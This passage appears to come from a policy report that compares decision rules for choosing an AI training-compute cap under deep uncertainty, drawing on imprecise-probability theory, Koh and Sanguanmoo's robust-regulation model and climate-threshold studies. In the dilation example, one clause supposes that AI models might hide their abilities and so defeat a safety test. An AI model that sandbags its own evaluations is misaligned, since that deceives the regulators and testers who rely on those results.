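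This approach would let a government use different evidence for different thresholds. Mistakes in a reporting threshold matter less, so regulators could rely on a central estimate, such as sixfold algorithmic progress a year. A hard cap meant to prevent extinction would also have to allow for the published estimates of sixtyfold progress. In the step variant with a very large loss, every cap above 24 has nearly the same worst outcome, so the parties would judge all of them with nearly their widest set of distributions, and the result would be close to maximin.

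Hill's method requires less detail than the smooth ambiguity model, because the parties only have to order their sets by confidence, without weighting each distribution. It also separates beliefs from caution, so two governments could accept the same nested sets and disagree only about which one to use for a compute cap. They would still have to settle that disagreement, and the theory does not specify how quickly the sets should widen as the stakes rise. *Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill, 2016) presents a later version, which treats preferences as indeterminate when confidence in the relevant beliefs does not match the stakes. Many governments are in that position on AI, but this version does not determine what ceiling they should set.

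An expert panel could supply the nested sets if it reported its confidence in each probability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses separate terms for likelihood and confidence, and Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2017), in *Climate change assessments*, examine how decision makers could use both in a formal model. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* argues that the IPCC could not apply a related proposal coherently and that adopting it could mislead readers. In *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025) reply to criticism of that proposal, which they intended to make the IPCC's findings more consistent. An expert panel on the danger onset would have far less data for deciding what "high confidence" means.

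### Turning down a sure gain

Elga argues that no rational person can have imprecise probabilities at all. Suppose someone's probability for rain tomorrow is anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent. Elga offers two bets, one straight after the other, and announces both in advance:

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Together the bets guarantee a profit of $5. But bet A has an expected value of −$5 if the probability of rain is 80 per cent, and bet B has an expected value of −$7.50 if it is 10 per cent. Someone who considers each bet separately may therefore refuse both. Unlike a Dutch book, this causes no loss, but it gives up a guaranteed $5. Elga thinks any rule that allows someone to refuse both must be wrong.

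Elga considers several ways to repair the rules. The decision maker could bet according to the midpoint of the interval, here 45 per cent, but then there is little reason to object to precise probabilities. A rule could let refusing bet A narrow the interval so that bet B becomes attractive, but refusing a bet provides no evidence about the weather. The decision maker could also plan to accept B after refusing A. Elga replies that someone who cares only about money faces the same possible gains and losses from B whether or not she was offered A, so the earlier offer cannot change what it is rational to do.

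In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) conceded that the argument fails against the lowest-expected-value rule if the decision maker looks ahead. Once she has accepted A, accepting B guarantees her $5, while refusing it leaves her with a bet that could have a negative expected value, so she would accept B. If she refuses A, she will also refuse B and end up with nothing. Because she foresees both outcomes, she accepts A.

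E-admissibility does allow her to refuse both, and Levi accepted this consequence. *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) argues that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices. The Stanford encyclopedia adds that a similar argument would show that no two goods are ever incomparable, which seems too strong a conclusion.

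Treaty negotiators could easily make the mistake in Elga's example. Suppose building a larger inspectorate is worthwhile if danger begins early, and preparing data centres for a higher cap is worthwhile if it begins late. Committees that considered the projects separately might reject each as too speculative, even if the two together were certain to be worthwhile. Negotiators can avoid this by considering the projects together.

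### Learning from evidence

Very wide sets can make learning impossible. If one distribution in the set puts all its probability on danger beginning at 24, no evidence short of proof will change it, and the lowest-expected-value rule will keep the cap at 24. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Walley replied that a set containing every distribution is a trivial model of belief from which people should not expect to learn much, but that even slightly narrower sets can give reasonable results. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, also argues that inertia is not a problem for a large class of imprecise beliefs. Every distribution in the worked example gives at least 90 per cent of its weight to the uniform distribution, so evidence can still change them all.

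Evidence can also widen the range of probabilities, an effect called dilation. The philosopher Roger White illustrates it with a fair coin. Suppose you have no idea whether danger begins below 10^26 FLOP. A friend who knows writes the true answer, "it does" or "it doesn't", on the heads side and the false one on the tails side. She hides which side is heads and tosses the coin, and you see "it does" facing up. The coin has therefore landed heads if and only if danger begins below 10^26. Your probability for heads was exactly 50 per cent, and now it could be anything from 0 to 100. The same would have happened if "it doesn't" had landed facing up.

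White finds it absurd that you could start with a precise probability while knowing that it will widen into a range whatever you see. The Stanford encyclopedia replies that the two results leave you in different states. A committee member who is confident that danger begins below 10^26 becomes more confident of heads after seeing "it does" and less confident after seeing "it doesn't". Each member reasons correctly, and the range widens only because the members disagree about what the result means.

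Dilation can still lead to bad decisions about a cap. Suppose everyone agrees that danger begins at 25 with a probability of 10 per cent and otherwise at 26 or above. A cap of 25 has a certain payoff of 1. A cap of 26 has a payoff of −3 if danger begins at 25 and 2 if it doesn't, so its expected payoff is 1.5 and the parties choose it. Someone then offers them a test of whether danger begins at 25. All anyone knows about its accuracy is that it is right between 20 and 90 per cent of the time, whichever answer is true, perhaps because models might hide their abilities.

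If the test indicates danger at 25, the probability of danger there is between 3 and 50 per cent. If it indicates no danger at 25, the probability is between 1 and 31 per cent. The upper end is above 20 per cent in both cases, so under the lowest-expected-value rule the parties switch to a cap of 25 whatever the result. They know this before they run the test, and would give up as much as half a unit to avoid the test, since without it they can choose a cap with an expected payoff of 1.5. Elga acknowledges in errata that the rule has this weakness and sometimes requires people to give up value to avoid relevant information.

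The parties could instead agree before the test how they will respond to each result. Elga doubted that a plan could bind someone who cares only about money, but states have reasons to keep a treaty commitment that other states rely on. With this test, the best plan under the lowest-expected-value rule is to keep the cap at 26 and ignore the result. If the test were known to be right at least 70 per cent of the time, it would be slightly better to set the cap at 25 after a warning and at 26 otherwise.

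## Hard limits when developers know more than the regulator

So far, this report has assumed that everyone involved in choosing a cap has the same evidence. In practice, the companies that train models run most of the tests on them, see the results first and decide whether to continue. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo study what a regulator should do when it does not know what, if anything, a developer will learn. They revised the paper in November 2025 and wrote a sequel in 2026.

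### The developer and the regulator

In the model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and the developer and the regulator start with the same probability that it is beneficial. The developer raises the level of the technology step by step and cannot lower it, because people who have learned to build something do not forget how. The paper gives the number of FLOP used to train frontier models as one example of a level, so a limit on the level can stand for a compute cap.

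As the level rises, the developer privately learns more about whether the technology is harmful, and it can stop at any point. The regulator announces in advance the tax or subsidy the developer will face for stopping at each level, and can ban a level by making its tax infinite.

The main assumption is that, whatever the evidence, the developer wants to go at least as far as the regulator does. This could be because the developer bears only part of the harm, collects an unusually large share of the benefit, or is less averse to risk.

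The regulator judges each tax schedule by its expected payoff if the developer learns in whatever way is worst for the regulator. This applies maximin to how the developer learns, but not to the danger itself, which keeps its starting probability.

### A fixed charge and a hard quota

Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that no schedule guarantees the regulator more than a fixed charge combined with a hard quota. The developer pays the charge once to take part, and can then go as far as the quota without paying more, but must stop there.

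The developer might learn nothing, so no schedule can guarantee the regulator more than it would get by choosing the best level from the starting probability alone. A quota at that level guarantees at least that much. If the developer reaches the quota, the regulator gets the level it chose. If the developer stops earlier, it has received bad news, and the regulator would also have wanted to stop because the developer is more eager to scale up than the regulator is.

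Below the quota, the developer therefore responds fully to bad news. A tax on each further step could distort that response by making the developer stop while the technology still looked good. At the quota, even a developer with excellent private evidence has to stop, because the regulator cannot distinguish it from one with mediocre evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo show in the revised paper that asking developers to report what they know does not improve the guarantee.

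The charge equals the gain a developer would expect from reaching the quota if it learned nothing along the way. Such a developer is just willing to take part, and a better-informed one is at least as willing. The revised paper leaves the charge out of its main result because its regulator no longer counts revenue as a gain.

The argument for a quota also holds in the illustrative model, whose numbers are not estimates. Suppose everyone starts with the uniform distribution from 24 to 29, and developers get all the benefit of extra compute but bear only 2 of the 5 units of harm. Without a cap, developers who learned nothing more would go to 26.5, where the chance that danger has begun reaches one in two. The regulator's best cap is 25, with an expected payoff of 0.5, and developers' private information cannot lower the expected payoff under that cap. For example, if tests at 24.5 convinced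 a developer that danger had begun at 24.2, it would stop there and avoid the 2 units the world would have lost if it had continued to 25.

### How the absence of disaster keeps development going

The quota protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call "weak optimism". A weakly optimistic developer is confident enough to continue, but the regulator would want to stop if it held the same belief.

A simpler version of the illustrative model shows how this can happen. Suppose danger begins at either 24 or 29, with a 40 per cent chance of 29. Each order of magnitude of compute then gains the world 1 unit if the technology is beneficial and loses it 4 if the technology is harmful. A developer that bears 2 units of the harm gains 1 in the first case and loses 1 in the second. It will continue if it is at least 50 per cent sure that the technology is beneficial, while the regulator would want to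 be 80 per cent sure.

With no further information, the developer stops at 24 and the world loses nothing. Now suppose it has a safety test that catches a third of harmful systems and never raises a false alarm. Out of 100 systems, 40 are beneficial and 60 are harmful, and the test catches 20 of the harmful ones. Half of the 80 that pass are beneficial, so the developer takes all 80 to 29. The average payoff is

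(40 × 5 − 40 × 20) ÷ 100 = −6.

An honest but weak test has made the outcome much worse than no test would. A cap of 24 would prevent this loss but would give up 2 units on average if the test were perfect.

In the paper, developers can also be risk-averse and need more confidence for each further step. The worst learning process then builds that confidence gradually. Bad news could arrive at any level, and each step without it reassures the developer just enough to continue. Koh and Sanguanmoo think this pattern is natural when harms are rare and extreme, as with an engineered pandemic or an AI catastrophe. The developer is right to treat the absence of disaster as some evidence of safety, but it needs less evidence than the regulator would.

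AI companies often cite learning as a safeguard. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued that the best way to make AI safe is to release it gradually and learn from experience. Koh and Sanguanmoo reply that learning alone should not reassure anyone, because learning a little can lead to worse results than learning nothing.

### Why a tax protects less well

Unlike a quota, a tax would let developers with strong evidence of safety continue. In the example with two possible onsets, a tax of 0.6 units per order of magnitude would make the developer use the same threshold as the regulator. The developer would gain 0.4 units if continuing was safe and lose 1.6 if it was not, so it would continue only if it was at least 80 per cent sure of safety.

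However, the government can set this tax only if it knows how much of the harm the developer bears. If the developer bears 1 unit instead of 2, the same tax leaves it with a gain of 0.4 or a loss of 0.6. It then continues when only 60 per cent sure, and the worst expected payoff is −3.3. If the later possible onset and the highest possible cap were both 34 instead of 29, the worst payoff would be −6.7. The loss grows with the level the technology could reach, so without a limit on that level, the loss is unbounded.

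Even when the regulator knows the developer's preferences, a steady tax may align them with its own only at the starting belief, and the gap can reopen as the developer becomes more confident. In one example in the revised paper, consumption grows exponentially with the technology if it is beneficial and shrinks exponentially if it is harmful. The regulator's risk aversion is 2 on a standard scale. If the developer's is 1.6, the regulator's worst payoff levels off at about −3 as the highest possible level rises, but if it is 1.4, the worst payoff falls without limit. The same dividing line applies under any steady tax that leaves the developer less cautious than the regulator.

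A tax that rises steeply enough can prevent unlimited losses, because going further eventually stops being worthwhile for the developer. Koh and Sanguanmoo describe a hard quota as the extreme case of such a tax. But they prove that if the developer's preferences are also unknown, and the possible harm eventually far exceeds the possible benefit, any tax schedule without a hard limit can lead to arbitrarily large losses.

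*Prices vs. Quantities* (2026) also favors quantity limits in a different setting, where a regulator is unsure of both the costs and the benefits of reducing something like pollution. It assumes that each unit of reduction brings the same benefit, a case in which Martin Weitzman's classic 1974 analysis favors a tax.

Subsidizing development below the quota can give the same worst-case guarantee as leaving it untaxed. But Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that steady subsidies never do better and sometimes do worse, because a developer paid to continue responds less to bad news. They cite a legal review of "regulatory sandboxes", which let firms test financial products within limits. The review found that some regulators had become cheerleaders for the firms they supervised. A government that subsidized its national AI companies up to a treaty's cap could likewise weaken their reasons to stop early.

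### Moving the quota

A permanent quota would hold back a technology that turned out to be safe. The third theorem in the 2024 version therefore assumes the regulator also learns, though never more than the developer. The quota with the best guarantee then changes only with the regulator's own beliefs.

The regulator should not raise the quota just because a developer claims to be confident or reaches the limit, since even a weakly optimistic developer would do both. It can raise the quota based on tests by its own inspectors, or on the treaty triggers discussed under robust decision making if inspectors can measure them independently.

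The regulator should also plan for what it expects to learn. If inspectors could detect danger as soon as a training run crossed the onset, the best policy in the base case would be to raise the cap in tiny increments until they detected danger. This would raise the expected payoff under the uniform distribution from 0.5 to 2.5. In the step variant with a fixed loss of 10, the cap would stay at 24 because detection would come after the damage.

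Drug trials already work much like this. The company can stop at any time, and between phases the regulator decides whether more people may take the drug. Regulators know how to learn from a drug trial, but nobody knows how much we will learn from the next generation of AI models about the safety of later ones. Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest that AI regulators may have to invest in producing evidence themselves.

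A regulator must also be willing to keep the quota when a developer reaches it and asks for more. The revised paper proves that, when the developer's learning and preferences are unknown, a moving limit with no tax below it is the only rule that gives the best guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it midway. The uniqueness proof assumes a finite number of technology levels. At the limit, the regulator still cannot rule out weak optimism, so it has no reason to grant the request, though political pressure could make it do so.

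### What fixes the level of the quota

The quota in this model depends on the probability the regulator assigns to the technology being harmful. In the revised version, the quota is the level with the highest expected payoff. The illustrative cap of 25 therefore comes from the uniform distribution and has all the problems of default probabilities. The 2024 version adds the developer's expected gain, which the regulator collects through the charge. If developers bear 2 units of harm, this raises the cap to about 25.4. A treaty body worried about extinction would have little reason to allow more compute to raise revenue.

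Koh and Sanguanmoo say their results concern the form of the limit, not its level. A treaty body without a credible probability would have to set the cap by another method, but it could still use their argument for a hard limit, because the reasoning about early stopping works for any cap. For example, the set of distributions in the previous section gave a cap of 24.56, with a lowest expected payoff of 0.14. Private learning could not push the expected payoff below 0.14, as long as developers based their beliefs on the correct distribution in the set.

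Because algorithms improve, a fixed compute cap also works as a quota that loosens over time, whatever the regulator has learned.

### Many developers, imperfect enforcement

The model has a single developer. Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest that a race between companies can be treated as one developer that is more willing to take risks, but this ignores that competitors may learn different things. If three developers independently ran the weak safety test on a harmful system, there would be a 96 per cent chance that at least one found nothing wrong. A hard cap would still stop that developer eventually, but below the cap, early stopping would bring its full benefit only if developers shared bad test results.

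The model also assumes that nobody can exceed the quota, so its guarantee does not cover a developer that trains in secret. The most optimistic developers have the strongest reason to do this. The revised paper leaves international coordination to later work.

The assumption that the developer is keener than the regulator to continue may also fail. A government seeking a military advantage might want to continue after its companies wanted to stop, and so have a reason to pay them to go on. The revised paper also assumes that a developer certain of harm would want to stop. This is plausible for extinction, which would kill the developer's own staff, but less so for crimes against strangers. In the illustrative model, a developer that bore less than 1 unit of the harm would continue to the cap even if it knew that danger had begun, so only the cap would limit the damage.

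### Learning by waiting

In the 2024 model, the developer learns only by advancing the technology. The sequel, *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), adds learning that happens as time passes. With this addition, the best guarantee comes from a separate ceiling for each period, which can rise as the regulator learns but never falls. Waiting delays the benefits, but it lets problems appear before the technology advances further and gives safety researchers time to make a harmful technology safe. A treaty could do this by limiting how much its cap may rise each year.

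Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments now looks premature, since more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and have taught researchers a lot. They may be right, but a weakly optimistic developer would also point to the lack of harm so far.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) also favor going slowly in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, but they study how quickly firms in different sectors should adopt a technology while society learns about its risks. They find that adoption should be gradual and typically speed up over time. If the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, adoption should be slower when that productivity grows faster. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, they tentatively suggest combining a tax on machine learning with restrictions on its use in particular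 sectors.

Acemoglu and Lensman include a tax in their recommendation partly because firms in their model know no more about the danger than the regulator does. The regulator can then base the tax on what everyone knows, without worrying that private evidence will lead a developer to continue too far. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that developers know more than the regulator, which is more realistic for training frontier models, where developers usually see the evidence first. Acemoglu and Lensman's model is more useful for deciding how quickly hospitals or banks should adopt systems that a cap has already allowed.

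## What these rules recommended for climate thresholds

Climate policy poses a problem much like choosing a compute cap, because parts of the climate may change abruptly once carbon dioxide passes a level that nobody can specify. Researchers have applied several of the decision rules to this problem, using much more detailed models than the illustrative one.

The simplest example is a lake that algae suddenly overrun if pollution exceeds an unknown threshold. In *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, Lempert and Collins (2007) used a computer simulation of such a lake to compare expected utility, the precautionary principle and robust strategies. They preferred robust strategies when the damage might be catastrophic, its probability was deeply uncertain, and the decision maker had enough options to find a robust one. Negotiators choosing a fixed compute cap may not have enough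 options. For example, no fixed cap keeps regret to 4 or less in the step variant with a loss of 10.

### One hundred models and one hundred policies

Economists compare climate policies using integrated assessment models, which connect emissions to warming and warming to economic losses. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026) builds 100 of these models from published parts: five scenarios for population, growth and emissions, two climate models, two versions of the cost of cutting emissions, and five estimates of the economic damage from warming.

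For each of the 100 models, they calculated the path of emissions cuts with the highest expected welfare. They then tested each of these policies in every model, which gave 10,000 results. Where a quantity within a model had published probabilities, they averaged over its possible values, but they assigned no probabilities to the models themselves.

The policy with the smallest maximum regret reaches zero carbon dioxide emissions in 2050, then removes more from the air than the world emits. About 80 per cent of the candidates reach zero only after 2050, and 30 per cent only after 2100. Under the minimax-regret policy, peak warming averages 2.2°C across the 100 models and never exceeds 2.6°C. Across all 10,000 results, peak warming averages 2.6°C and reaches as high as 5°C. A path that maximizes average welfare, with equal weight on every model, reaches zero nearly thirty years later than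 the minimax-regret policy.

Rennels and colleagues found that emitting too much carbon caused about four times the average regret of emitting too little, and about fifteen times the maximum regret. They compared policies that missed the ideal total by about 500 billion tonnes of carbon in either direction, which is several decades of the world's emissions.

The largest regrets came from models in which warming slows economic growth instead of only reducing each year's output. Because slower growth compounds, an economy growing at 1 per cent a year instead of 2 would be half the size after 70 years. Policies designed for an optimistic emissions scenario also did badly when emissions turned out higher.

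The model with growth effects projected that, over several centuries, cold countries such as Finland and Mongolia would gain thousands of times their normal output, so the researchers manually capped gains at 500 per cent. Earlier work had used a cap of 100 per cent. Choices like this may matter a lot under minimax regret, because the most extreme models determine the answer.

### Where the thirty-year gap comes from

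Rennels and colleagues attribute their result to switching from expected welfare to regret. As a check, they also picked the candidate policy with the smallest average regret. It cuts emissions almost as fast as the minimax-regret policy and also reaches zero in 2050, though net emissions don't turn negative for several more decades. They conclude that the result does not depend much on whether they minimize average or maximum regret.

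But minimizing average regret is the same as maximizing average welfare, because the best achievable welfare in each model doesn't depend on the policy chosen. In the whole-number table of the illustrative model, whose numbers are not estimates, each cap's average payoff and average regret add up to 2.5, so the cap with the lowest average regret has the highest average payoff. For example, a cap of 24 has an average payoff of 0 and an average regret of 2.5, while a cap of 25 has an average payoff of about 0.17 and an average regret of about 2.33.

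The candidate with the smallest average regret is therefore also the best of the 100 under equal weights, and it reaches zero in 2050. The slower equal-weights path was not among those candidates, each of which had to be ideal for one particular model. The researchers found it through an unrestricted computer search. The thirty-year gap must come from that extra freedom, or from imprecision in the search, rather than from a different attitude to regret. Applied to the same 100 policies, the two rules give nearly the same path until 2050.

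This matches the base case of the illustrative model, in which minimax regret and a uniform distribution both give a cap of 25. The rules can give different caps when the severity of the harm is also uncertain. If the harm ratio is equally likely to be 2 or 8, expected value under the uniform distribution uses the average ratio of 5 and still gives a cap of 25. Minimax regret gives 24.6, because the largest regret from too high a cap occurs at a ratio of 8. Climate damages seem similar, since the regrets were more lopsided at the extreme than on average. That may be why the minimax-regret policy removes carbon sooner after 2050.

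### Disagreement about how much the future counts

Climate economists also disagree about the discount rate, which determines how much less future costs count than present ones. At 1 per cent a year, a $100 loss a century from now counts as about $37 today. At 7 per cent, it counts as about nine cents. The right rate depends partly on future economic growth and partly on the ethical question of how much we should care about later generations.

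In *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy With Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022) applied minimax regret to disagreement about both climate models and discount rates. They combined six climate models with seven discount rates, from 1 to 7 per cent, and treated each of the 42 pairs as possibly correct. They compared the best policy for each pair, plus a policy of doing nothing.

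The table shows the largest regret from each policy designed around the British Hadley Centre's climate model, using middle values for damages and the cost of cutting emissions. Only the relative sizes matter here.

| Discount rate the policy assumes | Largest regret |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.48 |
| 2% | 0.34 |
| 3% | 1.07 |
| 4% | 2.06 |
| 5% | 3.19 |
| 6% | 4.40 |
| 7% | 5.63 |

Assuming a rate that is too high leads to much more regret than assuming one that is too low. If the Hadley model is right, a planner who assumes 7 per cent when the correct rate is 1 per cent has about seventeen times the regret of one who makes the opposite mistake. Of all 43 policies, the one with the smallest maximum regret, 0.27, assumed a rate of 2 per cent and a different climate model.

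DeCanio and colleagues repeated the analysis for nine combinations of damages and costs, and the rule gave a rate of 2 per cent every time. In seven of the nine, the chosen policy kept peak warming below 2°C even if the most sensitive climate model was correct. The two exceptions both had the highest assumed cost of cutting emissions.

They suggest that minimax regret could help people with different values agree, because it limits how bad the policy can look from anyone's point of view. Parties to a compute treaty could apply it to the harm ratio, which is also partly a value judgement. Suppose they refuse to rule out any ratio from 5 to 50. If they measure regret in units of benefit, as in earlier sections, the cap is 24.1. A ratio of 50 alone gives the same cap, so the parties who favor 5 have no influence.

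The result changes if the parties measure regret in units of harm. Each order of magnitude above the onset then counts as 1 unit of harm, and each order allowed is worth between 1/50 and 1/5 of a unit. The same range of opinions now gives a cap of 24.85. Neither unit is more neutral, so the parties would have to negotiate which one to use.

The climate result has a similar weakness. DeCanio and colleagues define regret as a difference in present value, and the present value of a constant yearly loss that lasts forever is seven times as large at a discount rate of 1 per cent as at 7 per cent. People who favor low rates therefore tend to have larger regrets, which gives their view more influence. A rate of 2 per cent may still be right, but that result depends on an assumption about how to compare people's values.

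### An abrupt change in the Atlantic

Neither study treats an abrupt climate threshold as one of its deep uncertainties, but *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty*, by Hall, Lempert and colleagues, does. It uses a version of DICE, a common integrated assessment model, in which an Atlantic current system collapses if carbon dioxide passes an uncertain level. It applies both info-gap and robust decision making (RDM) to the same choice of emissions policies.

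Three members of the team also used this version of DICE to test other decision criteria. They considered 2,662 possible states of the world, combining 11 values each for the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide, the rate at which the economy becomes less carbon-intensive and the damage from a collapse with two possibilities for whether the current is vulnerable to collapse. A collapse would cost 1.5 per cent of world output on average, with a small chance of a much larger loss. As in the step variant, crossing the threshold causes the whole loss at once, but here ordinary warming also causes damage both before and after the crossing.

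The three researchers first treated every state as equally likely and maximized expected utility. This led to emissions cuts of about 15 per cent in 2015 and 40 per cent in 2100. Including the threshold along with the other uncertainties raised the cuts by only a few percentage points by 2100.

Maximizing the average result in the worst 1 per cent of states instead raised the cuts to more than 20 per cent in 2015 and about 80 per cent in 2100. The analysis used this average rather than the single worst state, as maximin would, because the worst state kept getting worse with finer sampling of the possibilities. Maximin has the same problem with a compute cap if someone can always suggest a lower level of compute at which danger begins.

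They also tried two compromises. One was a weighted average of expected utility and the result in the worst 1 per cent. The other maximized expected utility while keeping the worst 1 per cent above a fixed floor. Varying the weight in the first or the floor in the second produced practically the same set of policies.

In the illustrative model, under the uniform distribution, a cap of 24.5 has the highest expected payoff of any cap that never risks a payoff below −2. A weighted average also gives 24.5 if the expected payoff has eight-ninths of the weight and the worst payoff has one-ninth. Negotiators might find it easier to agree on a floor than on weights, since a floor is defined directly by what they are trying to prevent.

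In the climate model, moderately strict policies greatly improved the worst cases with only a small loss in expected utility. Beyond a certain point, further protection against those cases required a very large loss.

The researchers then supposed that scientists would learn in 2075 whether the current was vulnerable. Planners who maximized expected utility hardly changed their plans, because the threshold had mattered little to them. Planners who considered only the worst 1 per cent also kept their plans, because a highly sensitive climate would be disastrous whether or not the current collapsed. Only planners who used a compromise criterion changed their plans noticeably, making larger cuts if the current was vulnerable and smaller ones if it was not. To them, the information could be worth about a fifth of the world's output in 2005, or roughly $12 trillion.

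A treaty body that applied maximin to a compute cap would likewise ignore any test result that did not change the lowest plausible onset.

### Info-gap and RDM on the same problem

Hall and colleagues found that info-gap and RDM led to "similar but not identical policy recommendations". The methods differ in the order of their analytical steps, how they treat gains and losses, and how they use imprecise information about probabilities. For example, info-gap measures protection from bad outcomes separately from the chance of unexpectedly good ones, whereas an RDM analyst who uses regret counts losses and missed gains on one scale.

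The researchers say that neither method strictly ranks the options and that both are meant to show decision makers the trade-offs. Sniedovich objects in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* that this description misrepresents info-gap, because Ben-Haim tells users to choose the most robust option for a given requirement.

Sniedovich also asks why the study needed info-gap's search outward from an estimate. It compared four emissions policies in 2,662 states, so a computer could easily have checked all 10,648 results. He also complains that the study did not publish the function that scored the policies, so he could not verify its findings. His point about checking every result is a good one for any problem of this size, and it applies even more to a handful of compute caps and possible onsets.

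The similar recommendations are also only weak evidence that info-gap and RDM would agree on a compute cap. In the step variant with a loss of 10, info-gap gave a cap of 25 for a required payoff of 1, because it does not account for how badly a cap fails. An RDM analyst who tested whole-number caps with a regret limit of 5 would accept only 24. This difference matters more when crossing the threshold could be catastrophic than when it would cost an average of 1.5 per cent of output.

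### From emissions to compute

When overshooting does much more harm than undershooting, the best policy is likely to be stricter than one aimed at the middle of the range. The climate studies support this general argument for a low compute cap, which holds for expected value as well as minimax regret. But Rennels and colleagues derived the asymmetry from models of climate damage, whereas the harm ratio of 5 in the illustrative model is an assumption. If the ratio were 1.5, minimax regret would give a cap of 27.3, above the middle of the range. Someone who expected a cap to delay many important medical advances, and thought the dangers were moderate, might choose a ratio like that.

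Concern about uncertainty does not automatically lead to a stricter policy either. Barnett, Brock and colleagues (2026) examine when and why such concern makes climate policy more active. Maximin can even favor having no effective cap, as in the step variant.

The evidence about climate is far better than the evidence about AI danger. Researchers can calibrate climate models against temperature records and estimate damages from how economies responded to past temperatures. Even so, the five damage estimates that Rennels and colleagues used disagree enough to produce much of the regret. A team that tried to build 100 models of AI danger would have no record of similar events and would have to invent many of the parts. Minimax regret would then depend on the most extreme models the team invented.

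Another difference is that warming depends on all countries' total emissions over many decades. A country that misses its target adds only part of the excess, and others can partly make up for it by cutting more or by removing carbon later. With AI, a single training run could take a developer from well below the danger onset to well above it. If crossing the onset once could cause a catastrophe, others could not make up for it by holding back. A compute treaty therefore needs much stricter compliance than a climate treaty.

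Governments could impose a compute cap much faster than they could end emissions. Rennels and colleagues limited cuts to 2.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year because faster reductions seemed unrealistic. A compute cap could apply to the next large training run as soon as a treaty took effect, and nobody would have to replace power stations or vehicles first. Governments could also raise the cap quickly if it proved too low, although they could not recover the benefits lost in the meantime.

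The Atlantic threshold depends on the physics of the ocean and atmosphere, and possibly on how fast the world warms. Unlike the danger onset, it does not fall as technology improves. So if a country holds its emissions at a safe total, its own contribution remains safe, whereas a fixed compute cap becomes less safe over time.

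## The ceilings compared

In the illustrative model, the decision rules give ceilings from 10^24 to about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. The table keeps the plausible range at 24 to 29 and varies only the harm ratio. These ceilings show how the rules behave and are not estimates of a safe limit.

| Rule | Harm ratio 2 | Harm ratio 5 | Harm ratio 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Minimax regret | 26.5 | 25 | 24.1 |
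| Expected value, uniform distribution | 26.5 | 25 | 24.1 |
| Lowest expected value, 10% free weight | 26.22 | 24.56 | 24 |
| E-admissible caps, 10% free weight | 26.22–26.78 | 24.56–25.11 | 24–24.11 |
| Info-gap, required benefit of 1 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

The caps are expressed as exponents of ten, so small differences between them are large differences in FLOP. A cap of 24.56 is about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, 25.11 is about 1.3 × 10^25, and 26.5 is about 3.2 × 10^26.

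Robust decision making (RDM) has no row in the table because it doesn't produce a single cap. Negotiators who would accept a regret of up to 4 could choose any cap from 25 to 28 at a ratio of 2, but only 25 at a ratio of 5. At a ratio of 50, no fixed cap would meet that limit, so they would have to accept more regret or redesign the treaty.

### Why the rules disagree

At a harm ratio of k, the expected-value rule sets the cap where the probability that danger begins below it reaches 1/k. Several of the other rules give the same cap as expected value would under a particular distribution. For minimax regret, that distribution is uniform. For the lowest-expected-value rule, it is one with 10 per cent of the probability moved to an onset of 24, and for maximin, it is one with all of the probability there.

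The effect of moving 10 per cent depends on the ratio. At a ratio of 2, the critical probability is 50 per cent, and the cap falls only from 26.5 to 26.22. At a ratio of 50, the critical probability is 2 per cent, so the weight at 24 alone brings the cap down to 24.

Info-gap gives 25 at every ratio because it selects the lowest cap that delivers the required benefit. That cap is stricter than minimax regret's at a ratio of 2, but at a ratio of 50 it allows about eight times as much compute. If danger began at 24, the cap's payoff at that ratio would be 1 − 50 = −49.

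The rules agree more in the step variant, where crossing the onset causes a fixed loss. If the loss is 10, every rule in the table gives 24 except info-gap, which still gives 25. If the loss is 4, every rule allows a cap of 29, although minimax regret and E-admissibility also allow some lower caps. Negotiators who thought all the harm came at once would therefore do better to argue about the size of the loss than about which rule to use.

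### When the harm is very large

Switching from maximin to minimax regret raises the cap more than 300-fold at a ratio of 2 and by about a quarter at a ratio of 50. As the harm grows, every rule in the table converges on the lowest onset the parties consider possible, except info-gap with a required benefit above zero. RDM also converges on it if the parties accept a regret of up to 5, since the caps that meet this limit run from 24 to 24.1 at a ratio of 50 and from 24 to 24.005 at a ratio of 1,000.

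The dispute is then about that lowest onset rather than the rule. At a ratio of 1,000, minimax regret gives a cap of 24.005. Raising the top of the range from 29 to 34 only raises the cap to 24.01, but lowering the bottom from 24 to 23 lowers it to 23.006, which cuts the permitted compute to about a tenth.

As the ratio rises, the cap that maximises expected value approaches the bottom of the range more slowly if the lowest onsets are very unlikely. Suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance that danger begins between 24 and 26 and a 99.9 per cent chance that it begins between 26 and 29, with each probability spread evenly over its interval. The best cap is 26.06 at a ratio of 50 and 26 at a ratio of 1,000. It gets close to the bottom of the range only at much higher ratios, reaching 24.2 at 10,000. Someone who trusts such a small probability can therefore take extinction very seriously and still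 reject a cap near 24. Maximin and minimax regret count the low onsets fully, however unlikely they are.

Info-gap is an exception only if governments keep requiring the same benefit. A government that came to fear extinction would probably require less, and if it required none, the method would give a ceiling of 24.

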